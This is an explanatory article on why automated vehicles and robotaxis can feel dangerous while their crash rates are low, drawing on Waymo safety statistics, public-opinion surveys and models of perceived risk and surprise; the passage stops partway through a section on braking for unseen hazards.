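# Why safe automated vehicles can feel dangerous, and how communicating intent changes that

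## Physical risk and perceived risk

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose automated driving system does all the driving, at least under set conditions such as certain streets in certain cities, so nobody inside has to watch the road. With driver assistance, the system may steer and brake, but a person has to supervise it and take over when it fails. Most people who encounter an automated vehicle today encounter a robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail with an app. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and other US cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

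Passengers in automated vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists near them, sometimes feel in danger when the chance of injury is very low. A robotaxi brakes on an empty street for no reason that the passenger can see. Another creeps up to a crosswalk while a pedestrian tries to work out whether it will wait. Nobody is hurt, and perhaps nobody was likely to be, but someone who has been frightened may refuse the next ride. Engineers and psychologists who study the problem distinguish physical risk from perceived risk.

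### From crash rates to a single ride

Physical risk is the probability of a harmful event combined with the severity of the harm. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from engineering standards, including MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, and ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which requires stricter development methods for components that carry more risk. In its simplest form, risk is $R = p \times s$, where $p$ is the probability and $s$ is a number for the severity. Minor injuries and deaths are hard to put on a single scale, so crash statistics usually give a separate rate for each level of harm, and readers must decide how to weigh them.

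Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, so the probability of one on a five-mile ride is 0.67 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1 in 300,000. (Strictly, the chance of at least one crash is $1 - e^{-\lambda d}$ for a rate $\lambda$ and a distance $d$, but the results are nearly identical for numbers this small.) Waymo compares its rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and the same calculation gives the per-ride probability for those drivers.

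| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Five-mile ride, Waymo | Five-mile ride, benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 950,000 |

Someone who takes two such rides a week for a year has roughly a 1 in 2,900 chance of being in an injury crash with Waymo, compared with 1 in 510 at the benchmark rate. The passenger's own odds of injury are lower, because Waymo counts a crash if anyone was hurt, including a cyclist or someone in the other car. It counts these crashes regardless of fault.

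### What perceived risk is, and what it is not

Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation seems to a person at that moment, whatever its physical risk. Researchers can record it almost continuously. In *What's the Risk?*, Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014) put a thumbwheel on a steering wheel and asked people to use it to keep moving a pointer between "Safe" (as much at ease as in a parked car) and "Unsafe" (in immediate danger of a serious accident).

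Studies often blur perceived risk with the related concepts of trust, comfort and acceptance. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, reviewed 114 papers and found no unified terminology. Trust builds up from past events and affects whether someone relies on a machine the next time. A passenger may trust a robotaxi after fifty uneventful trips and still flinch when it passes close to a cyclist. Comfort covers more than safety, since a jerky ride can make someone queasy without alarming them. Acceptance is the willingness to use the vehicle, and depends on price and waiting time as well as fear. Sirgabsou and colleagues note that perceived safety reliably predicts people's intention to use automated vehicles, but it is not the same as acceptance.

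The distinction between physical and psychological safety reached cars from research on robots that work near people. In *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017) argued that preventing collisions is only part of keeping a person safe, because harm can also be psychological. They put psychological factors in a separate category, alongside control, motion planning and prediction. Their definition of psychological safety, which Rubagotti and colleagues reproduce, involves "ensuring that the human perceives interaction with the robot as safe" and that the robot's motion, appearance, speech or other attributes cause no discomfort or stress. Psychological safety is therefore broader than perceived risk, since it includes freedom from fear, stress and any other psychological harm that a machine's behaviour causes. It is unrelated to the workplace idea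 of the same name, which concerns whether colleagues dare to speak up.

In *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) describe a person working beside a robot whose sharp tool moves at very high speed. The robot can prevent any injury, but the person is under constant stress, so it's hard to say that this person is safe in every sense that matters. Akalin and colleagues consider physical safety necessary but not sufficient for safe interaction.

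Sirgabsou and colleagues apply the idea to automated vehicles as a step towards a method for analysing psychological hazards. They claim that people can see a vehicle's completely safe behaviour as dangerous, or even as a threat, when it is unusual and the vehicle communicates its intention poorly. "Intention" here means what the vehicle is about to do, such as yield, pull out or stop, and need not imply a mind.

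The claim that a "completely safe" vehicle can frighten people by behaving strangely without giving them enough information comes from a literature review, not an experiment. It is also a weak claim, since a single frightened passenger in a safe car would make it true. Designers need to know how much of people's fear arises this way, and whether the strange behaviour or the missing information causes it. Because no vehicle is completely safe, the claim is only interesting where crash data show that physical risk is low.

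### Crash data beside public opinion

The largest body of such data for driverless cars comes from Waymo itself. By the company's comparison, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

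The public is nonetheless wary of driverless cars. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports Pew's nationally representative survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. It found that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who chose "not at all". Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. In the newest survey, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The most recent figures on fear specifically are from early 2025, when Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reported a survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation. Six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% would trust one.

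Living in a city with robotaxis does not seem to convince people that the cars are safe. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had driven 67 million miles by June 2026 with 65% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Yet most of the 1,280 county residents who answered a University of Southern California survey between February and May remained sceptical of the cars' safety, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 5% had recently used one. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that US drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains between 2019 and 2025 but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars, so the unease is not a general dislike of driverless vehicles. Drivers' most common worry, at every level of automation,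 was malfunction.

The difference between crash rates and survey results does not measure irrational fear. The two use different units, crashes per million miles and percentages of respondents, but there is also a more basic problem.

Most of the people in these surveys have never been in a driverless car (93% of Pew's sample), so they are describing an imagined ride, whereas perceived risk in the strict sense arises in a specific situation on the road. Among people who had already taken a driverless ride, 40% told Pew that they would feel very or extremely comfortable in such a car, but only 5% of everyone else did. Riding may reassure people, but those who choose to ride were also likely less worried to begin with, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

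Discomfort can come from things other than the probability of a crash, such as the prospect of sitting in a stalled car with nobody to talk to. Even a respondent thinking only about crashes may have a different comparison in mind from Waymo's. Waymo compares its cars with the average of all human driving in an area, including drunk and distracted driving, but a careful, sober driver deciding whether to give up the wheel wants a comparison with careful, sober driving. Waymo says a local benchmark for unimpaired drivers is difficult to produce because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

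Injury rates also leave out much of what frightens people, such as hard stops and near misses. Even among the collisions between vehicles or with objects that Waymo must report to the federal regulator, 41% changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, though a passenger might remember such a bump for weeks.

### How firm the crash figures are

Physical risk is an estimate, and some parts of it are much more certain than others. Researchers often call it "objective", which makes it sound directly measured.

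A car can have a low average crash rate and still be dangerous in rare situations. If one mile in 100,000 put the car in some odd situation where the risk was a thousand times the average, those miles would contribute only 1% of the overall crash rate. The fleet figure would look almost the same with or without the problem, but a passenger in that situation would be right to be scared. Waymo's figures exclude freeways and come from cities that get no appreciable snow. The improvement also varies a great deal by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

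Severe outcomes are rare enough that chance affects the estimates. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death means that about three occurred, 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, before allowing for error in the benchmark. Even the low end of that range is a large improvement. But at most some of the three crashes were fatal, which is too few to give a firm death rate.

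The human benchmark is also uncertain because drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, go unreported, but reporting may differ between cities. Without any correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. The gap would shrink, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

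Finally, Waymo publishes the analysis of its own cars. In September 2026 it called the data "unequivocal", though it acknowledges on its data page that no perfect "apples-to-apples" comparison between human and automated driving exists. Outsiders can check much of the work, because the crash counts come from reports that federal rules require Waymo to file, anyone can download the files, and the methods appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It would be better if an independent group also chose the benchmark. Still, for ordinary driving in these cities, there is a strong case that physical risk is low compared with human driving.

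### The same gap among human drivers

To find out how well feelings track risk, researchers need to measure both in the same place. Charlton and colleagues, at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, did this for conventional cars. Sixty-nine licensed drivers sat in a simulator and watched 36 clips of rural highway, filmed from the driver's position, while using a thumbwheel to rate how risky the road felt. The researchers measured physical risk with a national road-assessment score, which rates every 100 metres of highway on 13 features such as lane width, curvature and roadside hazards.

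Across 77 locations, the correlation between felt risk and the score was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.77 when the researchers left out the 20 intersections. People judged the risk of open road fairly well but rated intersections as far less risky than their scores indicated. One reason may be that the researchers kept other traffic out of the clips as far as possible, and an empty intersection gives viewers little to worry about. The score is also an estimate, based on road design rather than crash counts at each location.

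On open road, people overestimated the risk of sharp curves, narrow lanes and wire rope barriers (which are there to protect them), and underestimated the risk of ditches, narrow shoulders and poles close to the road. Eye-tracking with ten other participants suggests that people underestimated some of these hazards because they didn't look at them. As the car approached, the participants' gaze on average missed the poles and the ditch, though they did look at a roadside sign warning of a curve. People seem to have judged risk by how demanding the road looked to drive, and overlooked hazards that required no response from them.

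Charlton and colleagues also recount a 1980 British experiment in which Watts and Quimby had 60 drivers rate the risk along a 16-mile rural route. The drivers' ratings correlated moderately (0.37) with crash-based risk, and the five spots they rated most dangerous had no history of crashes. Watts and Quimby thought fear might have prevented crashes there, since people take care where they feel threatened. If so, perceived risk can reduce physical risk.

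Perceived risk also seems to depend on where a person sits. Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, collected risk ratings at 13 points on a 180-kilometre route from 13 drivers, 10 passengers and 14 people who watched video of the same points. Drivers gave the lowest ratings and video watchers the highest, with passengers in between. Only the difference between drivers and video watchers was statistically significant, and with groups this small, the gap between drivers and passengers could be chance. The ratings differed most on straight roads with good visibility. Starkey and Charlton attribute the pattern largely to control, although the video group also lacked the physical feel of the road. Everyone in an automated vehicle is a passenger, so a driver who switches to one may find an easy, straight road more worrying than before, even if the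 new car is less likely to crash on it.

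## How motion produces a feeling of danger

Passengers in an automated vehicle don't drive, but many still watch the road, and all of them feel the car move. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026), a study of passengers' brain activity, describes them as calm until the car approaches other road users, when they become nervous, watch nearby vehicles and imagine what could go wrong. Much of their information about danger comes from motion. They see how near the next car is and how quickly the gap is shrinking, feel hard braking and cornering, and know roughly how fast they are going. Several research groups have written formulas that use these cues to predict how much danger passengers will say they feel.

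### Time gap and time to collision

Traffic researchers often describe closeness in seconds instead of metres. The time gap, $d / v_s$, is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. It is the time the car needs to reach the spot where the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead is now. Time to collision, $d / (v_s - v_n)$, is the same distance divided by the closing speed, where $v_n$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. It is the time until the two touch if neither changes speed.

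A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 50 m behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s, has a time gap of 2 seconds and a time to collision of 10 seconds. If the leader were travelling at 5 m/s instead, the time to collision would be 2.5 seconds and the time gap would still be 2 seconds. When both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, however close they are.

People seem to judge following distance by the time gap to the car ahead. In the experiment behind *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, preferred time gaps varied from person to person, but a given person's threshold did not differ significantly between 50, 100 and 150 km/h, or between driving oneself and using driver assistance that controls the distance.

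The other driver's braking matters too. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) reproduces a formula from the same group's earlier simulator experiment, in which participants supervised driver assistance while cars merged in front of them and braked. They rated each event from 0 to 10. According to the formula, halving the smallest gap raises the rating by 1.7 points. If the merging car brakes at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can manage on a dry road, the rating is 1.2 points higher than if it brakes gently at 2 m/s². Having held a licence for twenty years lowers the rating by 0.8 points. The formula fits those events well but has no term for the participant's own speed or for anything beside the car.

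### Felt risk as difficulty

He, Happee and Wang wanted a model that would explain ratings as well as fit them. They started from a theory by the psychologist Ray Fuller, who argued that the feeling of risk follows the difficulty of the driving task. Their model, PCAD (potential collision avoidance difficulty), takes perceived risk to be the difficulty of avoiding a potential collision, weighted by speed:

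$$R = \lVert v_g \rVert \times \left(\frac{\lVert v_s \rVert}{v_{ref}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $v_g$ is the smallest change in the car's velocity that would take it off a collision course, $v_s$ is its current velocity, $v_{ref}$ is a reference speed such as the speed limit, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly speed counts.

To find $v_g$, the model first tests for a collision course, using a rule that pilots know. If another aircraft gets nearer but stays at the same place in the window, the two are going to collide. A car that one is overtaking also gets nearer, but it slides sideways across the view. Because cars are wide, PCAD tracks the lines from the front corners of one's own car to the rear corners of the other. If some of these lines turn left while others turn right, the other car is getting bigger in the view without sliding aside. If the distance is also shrinking, the model counts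 a potential collision.

The model then checks every velocity the car could have at that moment and classes those that would pass the test as safe. The difficulty is the distance, in metres per second, from the current velocity to the nearest safe one, whether the car reaches it by braking, steering or both. In He, Happee and Wang's example, a car travels at 16.7 m/s, 50 m behind another travelling at 8.3 m/s. It could avoid a collision by braking to match the other car's speed, a change of 8.3 m/s. But the cars would not meet for 6 seconds, so if they are 1.8 m wide, moving sideways at 0.3 m/s would also be enough. The difficulty is the smaller change, 0.3 m/s. At a distance of 10 m, the required sideways speed rises to 1.5 m/s. For a car straight ahead, the difficulty is roughly the car's width divided by the time to collision.

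The model leaves out lane edges and includes only one other road user, so a swerve counts as equally easy with or without a truck alongside.

So far, two cars at the same speed would produce no felt risk at any distance, which is clearly wrong. PCAD therefore works with perceived velocities instead of true ones:

$$v' = v + a\,t_a + v_I$$

The term $a\,t_a$ is the car's acceleration multiplied by a short time. It is included because people anticipate where a braking or accelerating car is heading. The term $v_I$ is an "imaginary" velocity that points the two cars at each other. It accounts for possible events, such as a sudden swerve by the other car or clumsy control of one's own car. Its size depends on a spread fitted to people's ratings.

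PCAD accounted for 90% of the variation in average ratings across the merging events with the imaginary velocity included, and 58% without it. The acceleration term hardly contributed. Its fitted time for the other car was 0.01 seconds, so a leader braking at 8 m/s² seems only 0.08 m/s slower than it is. In this version of the model, hard braking is frightening mainly because of the speed difference that soon follows.

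The speed weighting has barely been tested. The fitted value of $\alpha$ was 0.52, which would make the same difficulty feel about 70% as risky at half the reference speed. But the cars in the data all drove at similar speeds, and any value from 0 to 2.5 gave a good fit.

### The driving risk field

A rival model begins with an older idea, that perceived risk is the probability a driver assigns to an event multiplied by its consequence. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned this into a map. They picture a ridge lying on the road along the path the car would take if the steering wheel stayed still:

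$$z = p\,(s - v\,t_{la})^2 \, \exp\!\left(\frac{-r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The height $z$ represents the driver's belief that the car could end up at a point a distance $s$ along the path and $r$ to the side of it. The ridge is highest at the bumper and falls to zero at the distance the car, moving at speed $v$, covers in the look-ahead time $t_{la}$. The parameter $p$ sets its steepness, and its width $\sigma$ grows with distance and with sharper steering. Each object on the map also has a cost, and the perceived risk is the sum, over all points, of height times cost.

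The model therefore responds to objects the car is not going to hit. *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* (2020), which first measured the field, found that it is wider than the car.

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink tested the model against how people drive, without asking anyone how risky it felt. A simulated driver that kept the risk it calculated under a threshold cut corners, slowed for narrow lanes and moved away from parked cars, much as human drivers did in published studies. *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) later compared the model with drivers' reports. Eight professional test drivers each rode 12 automated laps of a Nissan test track, ready to take over, and said what they felt. The researchers marked a stretch of track as risky if the driver complained about it or took the wheel. In curves,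 the share of risky stretches rose with the model's values and closely followed a fitted curve ($r^2$ = 0.98, though for averages, which hide disagreement between drivers). Beside a parked van the fit was weaker (0.59).

Words such as "close" and "near" appeared in 105 of the drivers' complaints, far more than any other group of words. The model predicted low risk at the sharpest bend, because the car slowed down for it, and high risk at two gentler bends where the car ran close to the kerb. Drivers complained about those two. At intersections, some drivers complained or took over although the model predicted low risk. Kolekar and colleagues suspect that people brace for traffic that might appear, whereas the model includes only objects that are already there.

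He, Happee and Wang compared the two models on two sets of ratings, one from the merging experiment and one from an experiment in which obstacles suddenly appeared ahead of participants as they drove. Each figure below is the adjusted $R^2$, roughly the share of variation between average ratings that the model accounts for.

| Model | Merging, fitted to merging | Merging, fitted to obstacles | Obstacles, fitted to obstacles | Obstacles, fitted to merging |
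| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCAD | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Driving risk field | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

PCAD performed much better than the risk field when both used settings fitted to the other experiment. The risk field has no term for the other car's speed, so it assigns the same risk to a car pulling away and a car braking at the same distance. Its best-fitting look-ahead time was 1.2 seconds for merging and 8.1 seconds for obstacles, so that time is unlikely to be a fixed property of drivers.

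The team that developed PCAD compared the two models, and the risk field had a slightly smaller error on the obstacle data. Both models' predictions of individual ratings were off by more than 2 points out of 10. They predict how an average person feels about a type of event much better than how a particular passenger feels.

### A gap that a machine can survive

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 0.5 seconds (12.5 m) apart, and the leader brakes hard. If both cars can brake equally hard, then by the time both have stopped, the gap has shrunk by the distance the follower covered before braking, which is its speed multiplied by its reaction time. An automated vehicle that reacts in 0.1 seconds uses 2.5 m of the gap and stops 10 m behind the leader. A person who reacts in 1.2 seconds would need a 30 m gap to avoid a collision. With both cars braking at 8 m/s², the person would hit the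 leader after about 1.9 seconds, with a speed difference of 35 km/h.

The automated car reacts fast enough to avoid a collision at this gap, but a human driver would not, and the passenger judges the gap by human limits. With equal brakes, the time gap equals the longest reaction time that still avoids a collision. Before the leader brakes, the passenger sees nothing that reveals how quickly the car will react. Even during the braking, the two cars close at only 0.8 m/s and the time to collision never drops below 12 seconds, so the fear would come from the nearness and the jolt. Similarly, at equal speeds, all of the risk PCAD predicts comes from the imaginary velocity, which does not depend on how fast the machine reacts.

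The result depends heavily on the example's assumptions of equal brakes and no sensor fault. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower must brake at 6.4 m/s² or more, which worn tyres could prevent. A fault that delayed detection by another 0.4 seconds would use up the entire gap. A leader that hits something also stops much faster than brakes allow.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a more cautious rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under this rule, the gap must be long enough to prevent a collision if the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower accelerates until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. If moderate braking is 4 m/s², the required gap here would be more than 40 m, even with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. So a passenger who dislikes the 12.5 m gap may be right that it leaves too little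 margin for error, even though they misjudge how quickly the vehicle reacts.

The case is a thought experiment, and some automated systems instead leave far too much space. In tests for *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the Autoware driving system kept time gaps between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds. Humans follow much more closely. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers spent 28% of their car-following time at gaps of less than 1.5 seconds.

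One Tesla owner in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) felt completely safe when the car braked hard, because it reacted faster than the owner could have. This is a single comment about a driver assistance system under human supervision, but it suggests that beliefs about who is driving can change how the same motion feels.

### How felt risk rises and falls

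A single rating per event hides when the fear came and how long it lasted. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, tried to recover the whole course. They scripted 105 motorway events of four kinds:

- the car ahead brakes hard
- a car merges in front and brakes hard
- a neighbouring car changes lane towards the automated vehicle
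- the automated vehicle itself merges into dense traffic

Online, 2,164 participants watched six-second video clips of the events and rated the most dangerous moment in each from 0 to 10, which gave 141,628 usable ratings.

The researchers used these ratings to infer a continuous curve of felt risk for each event. They assumed that each scripted moment, such as a lane change or the start of braking, sets off a pulse of risk. The ratings determined the height of each pulse, and a separate simulator study, in which 25 people reported their feelings continuously, determined its shape. On nine simulator events that the researchers had held back, the inferred curves differed from the recorded ones by an average of only 0.29 points.

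In most events, felt risk rose around the manoeuvre and fell more gradually afterwards. The method partly builds in this pattern because its pulses have the same shape, although that shape came from people's continuous reports. The finding about duration is more informative. Two clips had nearly the same peak, 5.4 and 5.1. In one, the automated vehicle was following another car closely, and felt risk stayed near its peak for the whole clip, averaging 5.4. In the other, the car ahead braked, and felt risk averaged 2.8. An engineer who compared only the peaks would miss that people felt the risk of close following for much longer.

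He and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the curves from 36 measures of motion, then calculated how much each measure contributed to the predictions. While felt risk was rising through the middle of its range, cues of immediate conflict, such as closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash, made up 58% of the total contribution. When felt risk was steady at a similar level, they made up 43%. As felt risk fell, distance and speed contributed more again. If people weigh the cues the same way, a car that has already dealt with a hazard will keep feeling risky until it restores a comfortable distance. But the percentages describe the network, and He and colleagues caution against treating them as evidence about the brain.

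The network's average error on events it had not trained on was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the driving risk field. Motion therefore contains information that the hand-built formulas miss. It is less clear that motion explains felt risk in general, because the participants watched videos, felt no braking and could not be hurt, so they had little else to judge by.

He and colleagues also warn that they did not compare felt risk with objective risk, so their data cannot show how much the two differ, or whether a rating of 7, for example, is an overreaction or a sound judgement.

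### The same motion with a pedestrian ahead

A passenger's sense of danger depends on what the car might hit as well as how it moves. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people rode in a moving simulator that replayed the recorded motion of a real car. The car rounded a bend and stopped at a stop sign, in a calm style or a dynamic one with harder cornering and braking. In some runs a pedestrian crossed at the sign. Throughout the ride, participants turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

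Comfort dropped in the bend and under braking, then recovered, sometimes to a higher level than before. The drop was larger when the car drove dynamically. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm style but doubled the drop in the dynamic style. Yet the car moved the same way with and without the pedestrian, apart from the time it stood waiting.

Van Elburg and colleagues attribute the effect to the consequences of failing to stop, which are much worse with a person in the road. Multiplying the probability of failing to stop by its consequence would produce this effect, because if the passenger is sure that a calm car will stop, the probability is close to zero and the pedestrian adds almost nothing. The driving risk field has this form, and its map can assign a higher consequence to a pedestrian than to an empty stop line. PCAD would also respond to a person in the car's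 path, but it measures severity only by the car's own speed, so a cardboard box of the same width would have the same effect. The experiment did not include a run with a harmless object in the pedestrian's place, which would have tested the explanation.

The knob measured comfort, which includes more than perceived risk. Before the final runs, the experimenters also falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian, and one participant then experienced an identical run as more aggressive. Facial expressions would not have been a better measure. Software that classifies them found no reaction in 15 of the 24 people it could analyse, and eight of the nine who did react looked happy.

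### When passengers want braking to begin

Stange, Helweg and Vollrath (2022), in *Take a Seat!*, had 30 people choose when an automated vehicle should brake for a pedestrian or cyclist crossing at a junction. In a stationary simulator, participants pressed a button to start the braking, either at the moment they thought ideal or at the last moment they would accept. The table gives the average time to collision when they pressed it. The last two columns give calculated limits for stopping just short of the person with full braking at 8 m/s², using the reaction times from the short-gap example.

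| Speed | Ideal | Last acceptable | Limit for a person (1.2 s reaction) | Limit for a machine (0.1 s reaction) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 4.7 s | 3.3 s | 1.7 s | 0.6 s |
| 50 km/h | 4.5 s | 3.0 s | 2.1 s | 1.0 s |

At 50 km/h, an automated vehicle could in principle start braking one second before impact and still stop in time. Passengers wanted it to start 4.5 seconds before impact, and even the latest start they would accept came well before a human driver's limit. Drivers also leave a margin. The survey of driver models that describes the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule cites a study in which drivers in towns began to brake 3 to 4 seconds before a collision. The passengers' ideal is earlier than that range, and the latest start they would accept is near its lower end.

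Participants' timing and risk ratings did not differ significantly between the driver's seat and the passenger's seat. They accepted interactions that they called unpleasant at worst, and none that felt dangerous. But Stange and colleagues think the ratings may understate perceived risk, because the button gave participants a control that real passengers lack.

A designer could satisfy these preferences with gentle braking. Stopping from 50 km/h within the 41 m left at the last acceptable moment takes a deceleration of only about 2.3 m/s², or slightly more because the stop line lies short of the person. Braking early and gently adds a few seconds per trip but increases the physical margin, so here the same change would reduce both kinds of risk.

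### What a model of motion can reveal about mismatch

These models calculate felt risk but not physical risk, so finding a mismatch between the two requires a separate calculation of physical risk. If PCAD predicts a high felt-risk rating for a manoeuvre, and a calculation with the vehicle's real reaction time and brakes shows a large safety margin, the manoeuvre may well frighten people without putting them in much danger. Possible examples are following another car at a very short gap, if the brakes and sensors are good enough, and stopping late but under control for a pedestrian. The comparison can only rank manoeuvres, because a rating out of 10 and a crash probability have no common unit.

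Cases where a car feels safe but is dangerous are harder to detect from its motion. A failing sensor doesn't change how the car moves until the car responds wrongly, so neither the passenger nor a motion model has any cue that physical risk has increased.

The models also leave out causes of fear other than distance and speed. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers negotiated a motorway merge with another vehicle. One said that a larger distance felt safer, which any of these models would predict. Another complained that the automated car did not seem to know whether to accelerate or stop. PCAD's imaginary velocity represents uncertainty about the other car, but its spread is the same for every road user, so a hesitant car and a decisive one get the same value if they move identically at that moment. The models also omit surprise,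 though He, Happee and Wang acknowledge that the sudden appearance of the obstacles in their second set of ratings must have added to the felt risk.

Some engineers now combine perceived and physical risk in one score. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) adds a version of the driver's risk field to physical measures to pick out dangerous test scenarios for automated vehicles. This may help in choosing tests, since people often notice trouble early. But a high combined score could come from a frightening manoeuvre that is safe or from a dangerous one that feels ordinary, so anyone looking for a mismatch between perceived and physical risk would need to score them separately.

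None of the motion studies described here measured both kinds of risk for the same manoeuvres. Charlton and colleagues measured both for stretches of rural road in conventional cars.

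## Unfamiliar behaviour and broken expectations

A formula based only on distances and speeds gives the same score to a stop at a red light and an identical stop on an open road. Passengers probably feel differently about the two stops, because they saw the red light and expected the first one. Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, so it depends on the observer. A stop that startles a passenger may not startle the pedestrian the car is stopping for.

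### A number for surprise

Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, looked for a way to measure surprise in real traffic. All three worked at Waymo. They describe an expectation as a set of probabilities over what could happen next. Information theory already had a measure of this kind, surprisal, which is $-\log P(x)$ for an outcome $x$. Its drawback is that even the likeliest outcome gets a score above zero, although people in an earlier experiment reported no surprise when the outcome they most expected occurred. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the likeliest outcome and call the result Residual Information:

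$$h_r(x) = \log \frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}$$

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a green light on a clear road. The passenger thinks there is a 90% chance that it will keep its speed, an 8% chance that it will slow down and a 2% chance that it will stop. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| What the car does | Passenger's probability | Surprisal | Residual Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
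| Keeps its speed | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Slows down | 0.08 | 2.53 | 2.42 |
| Stops | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.81 |

A pedestrian on the corner has seen a child about to run into the road and thinks there is a 70% chance the car will stop. For the pedestrian, the same stop has a Residual Information of zero.

Expectations in real traffic concern positions on a road, which vary continuously. To calculate surprisal, an analyst first has to divide the road into bins, and the score grows without limit as the bins shrink. Residual Information avoids this problem because it uses a ratio in which the bin width cancels out.

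Dinparastdjadid and colleagues took their probabilities from a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict where road users would be. They tried the measures on two incidents that Waymo's sensors had recorded. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of its neighbour, and in the other, a car braked to a halt partway through a right turn. Two incidents can illustrate the measures but are too few to test them. Nobody asked the drivers how surprised they were, and the network stands in for a person, whose expectations may differ from the predictions of a model of average traffic.

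A low Residual Information score can mean either that the car did what people expected or that they had no firm expectation. At a four-way stop, for example, a passenger might think there is a 40% chance that the car will go, a 35% chance that it will wait and a 25% chance that it will creep forward. The Residual Information is at most 0.47 whatever the car does, even though the passenger has little idea what it will do.

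### Unusual, unpredictable and unsafe

Claims that a vehicle's behaviour is unusual, unpredictable or unsafe are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. A behaviour is unusual if human drivers rarely do it in the same situation, which researchers can check by counting. It is unpredictable if it differs from what an observer who knows where the vehicle is heading expects, so this judgement can change as the observer gains experience. It is unsafe if it adds to the physical risk for anyone inside or outside the vehicle.

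A robotaxi that keeps exactly to the speed limit on a road where everyone speeds is unusual, but after a mile it is predictable. Tailgating is common and predictable but still dangerous.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest that an event should count as a traffic conflict, or near miss, only if it involves both closeness and surprise. Safety researchers count conflicts when crashes are too rare to study, and they usually identify them by how close two road users came. That measure alone could include a cyclist who deliberately cuts close behind a moving car, a planned manoeuvre that few people would call a near miss.

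### A stop for something out of sight

Automated vehicles can brake for a hazard that the passenger hasn't noticed, such as a cyclist hidden by a van. To the passenger, the road looks clear and the car seems to brake for no reason.

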